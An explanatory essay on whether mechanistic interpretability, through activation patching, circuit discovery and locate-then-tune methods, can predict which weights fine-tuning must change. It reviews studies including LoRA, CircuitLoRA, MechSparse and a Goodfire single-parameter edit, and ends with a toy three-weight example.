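# Can knowledge of a model's mechanisms predict which weights fine-tuning must change?

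## Fine-tuning, mechanisms and what a prediction would have to say

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network on new data or towards a new objective. Developers use it to turn a general language model into a chat assistant, improve its arithmetic, correct a fact it has wrong, or make it refuse dangerous requests. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and a large language model has billions of them. Fine-tuning can change all the weights or only a small share. Changing only a small share saves memory and may protect abilities the model already has.

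Someone then has to choose which share of the weights to train. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of trained networks produce their outputs, seems to offer a principled way to choose, which is to find the parts that perform the task and train only those. This method is called locate-then-tune, and it is popular in work on editing facts and removing knowledge. It is much less clear whether it works for the reason its users give. Part of the trouble is that people mean four different things when they ask which weights fine-tuning "must" change.

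### Weights and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers revises each vector, and a final step converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next.

The vector at one token's position, as it stands from layer to layer, is the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a communication channel that runs through the whole model. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each block reads the stream, computes something and adds its output back in. With x for the stream as it enters a layer, and leaving out some rescaling, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey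 of practical uses of interpretability, write the two steps as:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Because blocks only add to the residual stream, the output of layer 3 is still available to layer 20, and two quite different layers can in principle make the same contribution.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block has several parallel heads, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine which earlier positions the head draws on. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what information it takes from them and how it writes that information into the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. Its up-projection, W_up, expands the vector into a wider one, whose entries are called neurons. A nonlinear function damps some of these entries, and the down-projection, W_down, maps the result back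 to the stream's width. Many researchers interpret the MLP as a kind of memory, in which W_up detects a pattern (say, the name of a landmark) and W_down supplies the associated information. "Component" here means a head, an MLP layer or a single one of these matrices.

In the classic design, the MLP has two matrices, and its wide vector is four times as long as the stream. Many newer models add a third matrix, called a gate. If the stream is 4,096 numbers wide, one layer of the classic design has about 67 million weights in its attention matrices and 134 million in its MLP matrices. Training even one layer of this size therefore involves about 200 million weights.

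### Training all of the weights, or some of them

Most developers pretrain a model on a large amount of text, then apply supervised fine-tuning, and then reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this the conventional pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts paired with good answers, and training raises the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. SFT can therefore move a model towards text it would rarely have produced, whereas RL mostly changes how often the model gives answers it already produces.

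Both work by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the training program computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the measure of error), then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Freezing a weight means skipping this adjustment. The frozen weight keeps its old value and is still used in the model's computation, but only the unfrozen weights change.

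Freezing whole layers is the crudest form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The most popular form is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in the paper of that name. They freeze a weight matrix W and learn an addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 4,096 × 8 weights in B and 8 × 4,096 in A, a total of 65,536, or 0.39% of the original. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first training step. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

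An adapter restricts the form of a change more than its location. The product BA can alter all of those 16.8 million entries, but the change must be built from only eight directions, which are too few for some tasks. Where to attach adapters is a separate decision. Hu and colleagues attached theirs to attention matrices and left the MLPs frozen for simplicity and to save parameters, not because of any finding about how the model did the tasks. A method that uses mechanisms to choose where to train has to outperform such choices of convenience.

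### How researchers find a mechanism

A mechanism is the set of components, with the connections between them, through which a model produces a given behaviour. The basic tool for finding one is activation patching. An activation is any intermediate value the network computes on a particular input, for instance the residual stream after layer 20 at the fifth token. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give about the plainest example. It takes two prompts and three runs:

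1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save all the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position overwrite the activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. If the answer doesn't change, the information was elsewhere. The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and position of interest.

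The second prompt determines which components activation patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the same sentence finds those that respond to the language. Patching does not detect components that would treat both prompts alike.

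The direction of the patch also matters. One can copy a healthy activation into a run with a spoiled prompt and see what restores the right answer, or copy a spoiled activation into a healthy run and see what breaks it. The two tests can give different results. If a component C produces the answer only when A and B both work, spoiling A alone breaks the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't fix it because B is still spoiled. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone fixes the answer, but spoiling A alone does no damage. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that restoring tests whether an activation is sufficient and spoiling tests whether it is necessary, and that neither result implies the other. Real models contain the second arrangement. When researchers knock out certain heads, backup heads take over part of the work, about 70% of it in a measurement by McGrath and colleagues that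 Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

Causal tracing is activation patching adapted to facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In a second run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens to obscure which building the prompt is about. In a third run, they keep the noise but restore a single activation to its value from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

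In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average across 1,000 facts. Restoring one state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLPs' contributions around that place, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They took this as evidence that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

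All of this is slow, since every component needs its own run on every prompt. The five models that Li and Subramani examined have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks each, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate. Let M be the score of interest, for example how far the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome", let a be a component's activation on one prompt and a′ its activation on the other. Then:

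estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The estimate is the difference between the two activations multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score responds to a small change in the activation. Two ordinary (forward) passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, so according to *AtP* (2024), three passes give an estimate for every node on a given pair of prompts.

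Attribution patching loses accuracy because it estimates the true effect, M(a′) − M(a), by following the tangent at a instead of the curve. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) analyses this error in detail. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), a paper broadly in favour of the method, found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in measured effects and were about twice as large as the measured effects. In a small demonstration on GPT-2 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so measuring the right few components exactly removes much of it. Attribution patching is therefore best used to shortlist components for exact measurement.

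Circuit discovery looks for a whole mechanism rather than single components. It treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and information flow between them as edges, and searches for a small subgraph, or circuit, that behaves like the full model on the task. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formulates this search as an optimization problem in which the circuit's output probabilities must be as close as possible to the full model's while at least a set share of the graph is left out. A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour is called faithful.

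In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, for example, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, descriptions of seven boxes and their contents ("The apple is in box F…") and asked what one of the boxes contained. They used patching to find 90 attention heads, then pruned those that contributed little, leaving 72. They then replaced the output of each head outside this set with its average, which removes whatever that head computes about the particular prompt. The model still answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as with all its heads intact. Guessing would have given 14%, and random sets of 72 heads scored zero. The circuit is convincing, although they searched only among heads and kept all the MLP layers running.

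Many circuits are less well established than this one. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually don't claim to have found the smallest set of components that can perform the task. Different search methods also find different circuits. Li and Subramani ran two methods on the same tasks and models and measured the overlap between circuits, which is the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across both circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between one method's circuits for two different tasks. Anyone who bases a prediction on a circuit therefore has to say which search method found it.

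### From activations to weights

Even if the search finds the right circuit, locate-then-tune still uses evidence about activations to choose which weights to change. Patching measures activations during one run on one prompt, whereas fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses in every run. For example, overwriting an MLP's output at the word "Colosseum" affects one sentence, but changing that MLP's W_down also affects how it processes other text.

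Training and attribution patching also calculate different quantities. For a matrix W that receives the input x and produces the output h = Wx, the training gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, multiplied by x. Attribution patching also starts from a gradient with respect to an activation, but multiplies it by the difference in that activation between two prompts. A component whose output hardly differs between the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts gets an attribution score near zero. It can still receive a large training gradient if its input is large and changing its weights would reduce the loss. The two quantities share a factor, so some agreement between them is likely but not guaranteed. A gradient also describes only the next small step, and fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

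In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) distinguish where a run of the model carries factual information from where best to intervene to change what the model will say. Causal tracing is a way to locate the information, but in their experiments this did not help them choose where to intervene.

A model that cannot yet do a task has no mechanism for it that patching could find. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma because the user must choose which weights to change before training, but the circuit appears only afterwards. Most fine-tuning is an intermediate case, improving something the model already does badly or in part.

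### Four questions about a set of weights

"Which weights does fine-tuning have to change?" can ask for any of four things.

- The **changed set** is the weights that unrestricted fine-tuning in fact alters.
- A **sufficient set** is one whose training alone achieves the desired behaviour.
- A **necessary set** is one without which no update achieves it.
- The **best set** is the sufficient set that does least harm to other abilities and gives the most lasting change.

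Suppose a house with a cold bedroom has four heating controls: a thermostat in the hall, a valve on the bedroom radiator, a valve on the living-room radiator, and a timer. The owner adjusts all four, and the bedroom warms up. The changed set is all four controls. Turning up the thermostat alone would have been enough, and so would opening the bedroom valve alone, so each is a sufficient set and neither is necessary by itself. The *pair* is necessary, because if both were stuck, adjusting the timer and the living-room valve would not warm the bedroom. The best set is probably the bedroom valve, because it leaves the other rooms as they were and nobody passing through the hall will turn it back down.

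Neither a list of what the owner touched nor a perfect plan of the pipes would have revealed any of this, although the plan would have helped in guessing. The same holds for weights. If fine-tuning changes many weights, that does not show that changing only a few would fail. If training a located component succeeds, that shows the component is sufficient, but many others might have worked as well. Hase and colleagues object on these grounds to "validating" a localization by editing the place it identifies. A successful edit doesn't by itself show that the place was necessary or the best available, or that edits work better where the localization is stronger.

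A set of weights is necessary exactly when training the rest of the network is not sufficient, so the way to test necessity is to freeze the set and train everything else. Knocking out a component and watching the behaviour collapse shows that the current model relies on the component, but not what the remaining weights could learn.

The set of changed weights also depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treat a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. They also tested whether training only the changed weights is sufficient. After fine-tuning a model in full, they went back to the starting weights and trained only those that had moved. This is a good test of sufficiency, but it isn't a prediction, because the list of weights to train exists only after the full run.

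### What a fair test needs

Before the main training run, the researcher must fix the localization method, the set of weights it selects and the size of that set, and predict what will happen when training updates only those weights. The researcher should also predict where training will fail. A method that ranks all of a model's layers by how promising they are can be tested more thoroughly than one that picks only the best layer, because the experimenter can train each layer in turn and compare the predicted ranking with the observed one.

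The test also needs a random control, a second run that trains the same number of randomly chosen weights on the same data for the same number of steps. Large models are so flexible that training almost any few per cent of the weights may improve performance on a task, so without the control, an improvement could be mistaken for evidence that the prediction was right. The control should also match the types of components trained, since an MLP layer and an attention head differ greatly in size. Li and Subramani built such a control for knock-out experiments. They drew random components from outside the circuit, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and attributed to the circuit only the damage beyond what knocking out the random set caused.

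Their results suggest that even a comparison with random sets is too lenient. The circuits beat the random sets on most tasks, but knocking out a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task only slightly more than knocking out the circuits of other tasks. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with the other. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, a located set may therefore do well because it contains parts that every task needs. A stricter test of locate-then-tune would add a run that trains the circuit of an unrelated task. At the level of single neurons, the circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next, which makes it hard to say which ones belong to the task.

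A choice of weights should be judged on how well the change generalizes, what else it affects and how long it lasts, as well as on the target task. For changes to facts, Hase and colleagues also measure whether the change carries over to paraphrases and whether it alters neighbouring facts, as when an edit about Paris changes the model's answers about Marseille. For broader fine-tuning, the equivalent is performance on tasks the training was not meant to affect. Durability can be measured by training the model further, on unrelated data or on a few examples of the old behaviour, and seeing how soon the old behaviour returns. Two sets of weights can do equally well on the target task but very differently on these other measures, where locate-then-tune is most promising.

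Few studies meet all of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that the field has no standard benchmarks for localization methods, so it is hard to tell whether these methods pick the right components. People who have looked at the evidence hold four different views.

The first view is that fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms the model already has, so a map of the mechanism shows where to train. The best-known evidence for this comes from Prakash and colleagues. The second is that many different sets of weights can produce the same change, so knowing where a behaviour happens is little help in deciding where to alter it. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Chen and colleagues defend a third view, that mechanisms move during training, so a useful map has to forecast where they will end up. The fourth view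 is that the weight changes depend more on the training method than on the task. It draws on measurements by Mukherjee and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning alters most of a model's weights and reinforcement learning alters only a small share.

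## The view that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms, which show where to train

Most of what a language model can do comes from pretraining. Fine-tuning is shorter and usually changes the weights in smaller steps. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, according to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. People who think fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms argue that such light training can build little that is new, so it must mostly strengthen, weaken or re-route the mechanisms that pretraining built. If so, a researcher who has located the mechanism for a task also knows which weights are worth training.

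The way gradients are computed gives some reason to expect fine-tuning to reuse existing mechanisms. One factor in a weight matrix's gradient is how strongly the loss responds to the matrix's output. This factor is large for a component that already affects the answer, but close to zero for one whose output later layers don't use, so the second component's weights barely change. Other things being equal, fine-tuning should therefore change existing mechanisms most.

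On this view, a mechanism's components should be a sufficient set to train, and probably the best set, because training them leaves the rest of the model alone. The view doesn't require them to be necessary. ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing single facts, is based on the same reasoning, as are attempts to remove knowledge by training the components that look it up.

### The same heads before and after training

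Prakash and colleagues found a 72-head circuit in the original Llama-7B that keeps track of boxes, then looked for it in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations with users, and Goat-7B was trained on arithmetic problems using LoRA. FLoat-7B had the same arithmetic training as Goat, but with all its weights free to change. Oddly, arithmetic training also raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%.

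The circuit scored 65% in Vicuna, 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat with every other head averaged out as before. These scores were 88% to 97% of the corresponding full models' scores. Random sets of heads scored at most 1%.

The heads also kept their roles. In all four models, the circuit finds the queried object's position in the text, passes it to the last token, and retrieves the object at that position. To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran the original and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into the original. Copying the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object was enough to raise Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic-trained models. The original model could evidently use the improved outputs, so training had not changed the format in which the model's parts pass information to each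 other.

This is good evidence that the old mechanism survives, but weaker evidence about where to train. Arithmetic training added 16 percentage points, but the original circuit accounts for only 7 of them in Goat and 6 in FLoat. The rest depends on heads outside the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search on the two arithmetic-trained models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. Finding the circuit before training would therefore have missed more than half of these heads.

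The copying experiment doesn't show whether a head's output improved because its own weights changed or because earlier layers now give it better input. The study also didn't include a run that trained the 72 heads with the rest of the model frozen, which would test whether training those heads is sufficient.

### Small additions to intact abilities

Jain and colleagues used small artificial models so they could know exactly which abilities each model had before fine-tuning. They made some by compiling a program into a transformer's weights and trained others on strings generated by a formal grammar.

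In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version of the pretraining data, 999 of every 1,000 counting examples asked about the letter a and only one asked about b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using only strings with exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore answer correctly by counting the a's, as before, and adding one. It seems to have learned to do this, because it did well on strings with one extra b and badly on ordinary ones.

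Jain and colleagues call a small addition of this kind a wrapper. After they fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the model able to count a's again and lowered its performance on the new task. The old ability had remained underneath the wrapper, since a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could also still detect the number of a's.

They repeated the test on models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again and measured how quickly the twists came back. One fine-tuned model started with twists in 12% of its stories and reached 56% after 30 training steps and 69% after 300. A control model whose pretraining data contained no twists also started at 12% but reached only 31% and 44%, so fine-tuning had suppressed the first model's ability to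 write twists without deleting it.

Both studies support the claim that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms, but they imply different places to train. In the box-tracking models, at least part of the improvement occurs inside the old circuit. In the counting models, the old mechanism stays the same and the change comes after it, often in the later half of the network. A researcher who located the neurons that count a's and trained only those would have trained the part that ordinary fine-tuning left unchanged. To predict such a wrapper, the researcher would need to know both the mechanism and the shortcut that training on the new data rewards.

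The learning rate matters too. In the compiled models, a higher rate and data without the shortcut did change which letters the model attended to. Jain and colleagues' finding therefore applies to fine-tuning with a low learning rate on tasks close to an existing ability, although most people fine-tune this way.

### A few thousand weights are enough, once someone has found them

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of weights that carries a newly learned skill. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Then they built a hybrid of the old and new models:

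grafted weight = old weight + mask × (fine-tuned weight − old weight)

The mask is 1 for the weights that take their fine-tuned values and 0 for all others. A second round of training changed only the mask, to find a very sparse one that kept the task loss low.

Fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, were enough to recover at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. On single-sentence tasks with about 4,000 training examples, average accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. The hybrids were also better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Random sets of the same size did much worse, as did sets of the weights that fine-tuning changed most. Knowing which weights changed, and by how much, is thus a poor guide to the smallest set that is sufficient.

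Panigrahi and colleagues also went back to the original model and trained only the weights in the mask, which proved sufficient. This worked about as well as grafting, and often slightly better. On one question-answering task it reached 87.4%, compared with 88.0% for full fine-tuning.

But the mask comes from a model that has already been fine-tuned. Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether one could find such a mask from the pretrained model alone, which a user of locate-then-tune needs to know. The result also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It held for plain gradient descent, but with AdamW, a very widely used optimizer, they found a good sparse mask only when they added a penalty that discouraged weights from moving.

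### Giving more capacity to the right layers

Later work tried to use these findings to improve fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier studies had mostly chosen tasks the model could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on five kinds of mathematical problem that it did badly on at first, and tracked how its circuits changed. The components in a circuit changed fairly little, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much.

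Their method, CircuitLoRA, puts adapters on every layer but gives a higher rank to the five layers whose connections change most. It beat standard LoRA of similar size by 2.46% on average. It also beat a control in which five randomly chosen layers got the higher rank. With rank 32 in the selected layers and rank 8 elsewhere, CircuitLoRA averaged 92.6% across the five tasks and the random version averaged 88.6%. Much of that gap comes from one task, continuing number sequences, where the scores were 92.2% and 81.7%.

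CircuitLoRA takes two circuits as input, one from before fine-tuning and one from after it, so the user has to fine-tune the model once before the algorithm can identify which layers should get extra capacity. These numbers therefore don't show that the layers can be predicted in advance. They do show that some layers make better use of extra capacity than others, which is useful to know.

One experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to a forecast. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, they chose the layers by merging the circuits for the separate steps, without using the circuit for the combined task. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 62.3% for random layers and 67.2% for layers chosen with the combined task's own circuit. Circuits from simpler tasks thus helped choose layers for a harder task, on which the model scored only 0.9% before fine-tuning.

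*IFCLoRA* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly used circuits to explain models after training, not to plan the training. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 did choose in advance which weights to train, using only the model as it was before fine-tuning.

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, ran the frozen model on a few dozen to a few hundred prompts. For each layer, they set the attention output to zero, then the MLP output, and recorded how much the probability of the model's preferred next token changed. They then put adapters only on the layers with the largest effects. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adapters on 8 of the 28 layers scored 59.1% on common-sense questions, compared with 56.9% for adapters on all layers. The advantage was between 1.2 and 2.2 points on four models with up to about 3 billion parameters, and close to zero on models with 8 and 32 billion.

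Their random control is only partly encouraging. On a test of Chinese text with 12 of 36 layers trained, the chosen layers gave a perplexity 25% lower than random layers. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The gap was 4.1 points, which implies a perplexity of about 12.3 for the chosen layers and about 16.4 for the random ones. Adapters on all 36 layers did far better than either, with a perplexity of 5.75.

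This method may also use little knowledge of the model's mechanisms. A layer scores highly if the model's output depends on it in any way, so a layer that every task needs will score highly too. When Zuo and colleagues analysed adapters after training, the first three layers ranked among the seven most important for all four of their datasets. Choosing generally important layers could therefore beat choosing at random, even without any knowledge of the particular task. Li and Subramani's results suggest the control that would settle this, which is to train the layers selected for an unrelated task.

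Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) ran a harder test in *MechSparse*. They used activation patching to score the heads and MLP blocks of Ministral-8B, then trained adapters on the highest-scoring ones. They compared this method with random selection and with rules that need little computation, such as picking the components with the largest average activations. The main task was to find names in Swahili text and list them, with their types, in a strict machine-readable format.

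| How the components were chosen | Score (out of 1) |
|---|---|
| Largest activations | 0.539 |
| Activation patching | 0.511 |
| Largest weights | 0.496 |
| At random | 0.433 |
| Gradient-based score | 0.338 |

Patching clearly beat random selection here, but it did worse than a rule that takes 19 seconds to compute, while patching took about 1.7 hours on a graphics processor. When Ha Xuan and colleagues trained four times as many weights, random selection scored higher than patching, 0.600 to 0.583, though in a single run. On English-to-Swahili translation, they found no reliable difference between any of the methods.

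Their explanation is that patching finds the components that respond when a name in the text changes, whereas the task also rewards getting the brackets and labels right every time. Patching did do slightly better at finding the names themselves. If they are right, the circuit was accurate for the contrast used to define it, but that contrast covered only part of what training had to improve.

### Training only the circuit

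Other methods follow the view more literally and use locate-then-tune. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, applied this to school-level mathematical word problems. (Nikhil Prakash also led the study of boxes.) Their method has three steps:

1. Take a correct and an incorrect solution that the model wrote to the same problem, and find the token at which the incorrect one goes wrong.
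2. Search for a small set of heads and neurons whose outputs, when doubled, make the model prefer the right token at that point.
3. Train only those components, for at most 50 steps, to prefer the right token.

They also skipped the second step in some runs and let training change any component. Accuracy on new problems, in per cent, was as follows.

| Model | Before | Located components only | Any component | LoRA |
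|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |

The located sets contain only 0.17% to 1.59% of the components, and training them alone is enough to gain 4.4 to 11.4 points. But unrestricted training did about as well on all four models, so most of the gain seems to come from the first step, which found the token where the reasoning goes wrong. LoRA did better on two of the four models, but it learned from whole solutions rather than single tokens, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the choice of weights.

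The main experiments had no random control, so they don't show whether another 0.17% of Gemma's components would have worked as well. The restriction also didn't clearly protect other abilities, since scores on general-knowledge tests hardly changed with or without it. The one clear exception came with a cruder way of choosing the token, where unrestricted training lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on a trivia test by 4.0 points and restricted training lowered it by only 0.4.

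Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) did include random controls in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, perhaps the most informative test of the view so far. They identified the attention heads that Llama-3.2-1B uses to judge sentiment in Indonesian, about 63 of its 512 heads. They then trained those heads, together with the model's small normalization weights, on 25 to 100 examples in each of four related languages, such as Javanese and Acehnese. For comparison, they trained the same number of other heads, chosen at random or because they seemed least relevant to the task.

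Training the circuit heads raised average accuracy in the new languages from 49.8% to 54.4%, and training the random heads raised it to 53.6%. In a model with 3 billion parameters, both methods reached 58.7%. Yet this larger model relied far more on the circuit heads. Knocking them out cut its accuracy on Indonesian by 54%, while knocking out the random heads cut it by 4%. Training heads that a model hardly uses for a task can therefore work almost as well as training the heads it relies on. Nur'aini and colleagues distinguish "editing" an existing mechanism from "recruiting" spare capacity elsewhere, and conclude that both happen.

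Side effects provide better evidence for training the circuit. The smaller model was tested on two tasks that the training had not targeted, recognizing emotions and sorting texts by topic. It scored 40.2% and 69.3% after training the circuit heads, and 36.1% and 64.3% after training random heads. After full fine-tuning, its scores collapsed to 6.1% and 12.2%. In the larger model, training the circuit heads still gave better results on emotions, but training random heads did slightly better on topics. Freezing most of the model prevented the collapse whichever heads were trained, and choosing the circuit heads added a smaller and less consistent benefit.

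Nur'aini and colleagues also ran into the limit that Chen and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg dilemma. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the 1-billion-parameter model was still not far above chance after some preparatory training in English, and restricted training then barely helped. Nur'aini and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to adapt an ability the model already has rather than create one.

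### Training a single number

All of these methods choose among heads, layers or individual neurons, which are units of the network's design. A mechanism may not line up with these units. A single matrix can be part of many mechanisms, and training it then disturbs them all. In a 2026 experiment, Goodfire, an interpretability company, used much finer units and got a much more selective result.

The experiment started from a decomposition of all the main weight matrices in a language model with 67 million parameters. Each matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder:

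W ≈ m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + m₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, from its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. The multiplier m is 1 in the original model. An algorithm learns the pieces so that, for any token, one can switch off as many of them as possible without changing the model's output, even when an adversary chooses the combination to switch off. A second AI model then writes a short label for each piece based on the texts where that piece matters.

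The Goodfire researcher wanted to destroy the model's ability to predict German while keeping its English. Fine-tuning could change only the multipliers of selected pieces. The researcher first selected 16 pieces with a numerical ranking, but according to their labels, most dealt with foreign languages in general. Only one, in the value matrix of an attention block, had a label that mentioned German alone. The researcher switched to training just that piece's multiplier.

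With about 4 tokens of German training text, this reduced the model's German to the level of random guessing, with very little damage to its English. LoRAs of rank 1 and rank 4 across the whole model needed 32 tokens to do the same. The best solution made the multiplier negative, so when the piece detected German, it wrote the opposite of what it had written before.

By mistake, the training objective protected English but not French, Spanish or Italian. The LoRAs often wrecked the model's performance in all three, as did the version with 16 pieces. The single multiplier left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian, and a closer look at the texts that activated the piece suggested that it wasn't purely German. The label correctly predicted the side effects for French and Spanish, but was wrong about Italian because it was incomplete.

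A further run shows which part of this knowledge was useful. The researcher trained a rank-1 LoRA on the same value matrix and left the rest of the model frozen. It needed fewer German tokens than the LoRAs that covered the whole model, though more than the single multiplier, and it still did heavy damage to French, Spanish and Italian. Yet changing the multiplier from 1 to m gives

W′ = W + (m − 1)uvᵀ

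which is itself a rank-1 update to that matrix. The LoRA could have learned exactly the same edit. Training led it to a different one, because nothing in the data favoured the edit that spares French. Knowing which matrix to train was therefore not enough. The useful knowledge was the pair of directions within the matrix, u and v, which fixed in advance what the update could affect.

This is the best support for the view, but it has serious limitations. The model is tiny and writes barely coherent text. The count of 4 German tokens leaves out all the German used to find and label the pieces, which the researcher concedes is in a sense cheating. The researcher also chose the single piece after the 16-piece version gave disappointing results. And rescaling existing pieces can strengthen, weaken or reverse what a model does, but it cannot teach the model anything new. This may be why the 16-piece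 version beat the rank-1 LoRAs when German text was scarce but lost to them when there was more.

Nobody has a map this detailed for a large model. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the company's interpretability team was turning from that goal towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for monitoring its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Because these tools describe activations, anyone who wants to use a large model's mechanisms to decide where to train it still has to work out which weights, and which directions within them, produce those activations.

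## The view that many different sets of weights can produce the same change

In Goodfire's experiment, two different edits to the same matrix both removed the model's German. People who hold the second view think this is normal. They think a large network can produce almost any behaviour with many different sets of weights, so there is often no single set that fine-tuning must change, however well someone understands the mechanism.

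### Two weights, two outputs

A network with three weights is enough to show the problem. It takes an input x and computes two outputs:

y = w2 · w1 · x

z = w3 · w1 · x

Let w1 = 2, w2 = 3, w3 = 1 and x = 1, so that y = 6 and z = 2. We can raise y to 12 by doubling w1, doubling w2, or choosing any other values of w1 and w2 whose product is 12. Doubling w1 also raises z from 2 to 4, because both outputs use w1, but doubling w2 does not change z.

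Even someone who knows the complete wiring can't tell which weight has to change. But they can predict that training w3 alone will fail, because y doesn't depend on it, and that changing w1 will also change z. So w1 and w2 are each a sufficient set, the pair is a necessary set, and w2 is the best set if z should stay the same.

Gradient descent won't find the best set by itself. At the start, the derivative of y is 3 with respect to w1 and 2 with respect to w2, so the first step moves w1 1.5 times as far as w2. If the steps are very small, training ends near w1 = 3.12 and w2 = 3.84, and z has risen from 2 to 3.12. The weight with the side effect, w1, has changed more than w2. Training avoids this only if the loss also penalizes changes in z.

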